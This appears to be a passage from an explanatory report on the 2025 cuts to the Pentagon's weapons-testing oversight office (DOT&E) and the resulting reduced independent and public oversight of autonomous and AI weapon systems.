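While the Pentagon is buying more autonomous systems, it has cut DOT&E, the office that oversees their testing. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Steckler puts the staff cut at nearly 74 percent and the budget cut at 80 percent. The staff figures probably differ because one is based on authorised posts and the other on people employed.

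The armed services still run tests with their own teams, but independent oversight of that testing has shrunk. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2024 the oversight office received $10.6 million to oversee more fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026 its list still included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes.

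Testing can be useful without being slow. GAO has recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly as a weapon develops, partly with digital twins, detailed computer models of a particular system. This suits software that changes every few weeks, but it requires people who understand the software. DOT&E says it needs more expertise in software and data analysis to measure the risks of AI systems, and it plans to study what expertise the recent cuts have removed.

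Outsiders can now see less of the test results too. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that DOT&E has removed its reports from public view, including some that had been available for years. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, and it is a reason to withhold some details about how to fool a particular sensor. But removing whole reports also hides whether a weapon passed its tests, and the law requires the office to publish its annual report.
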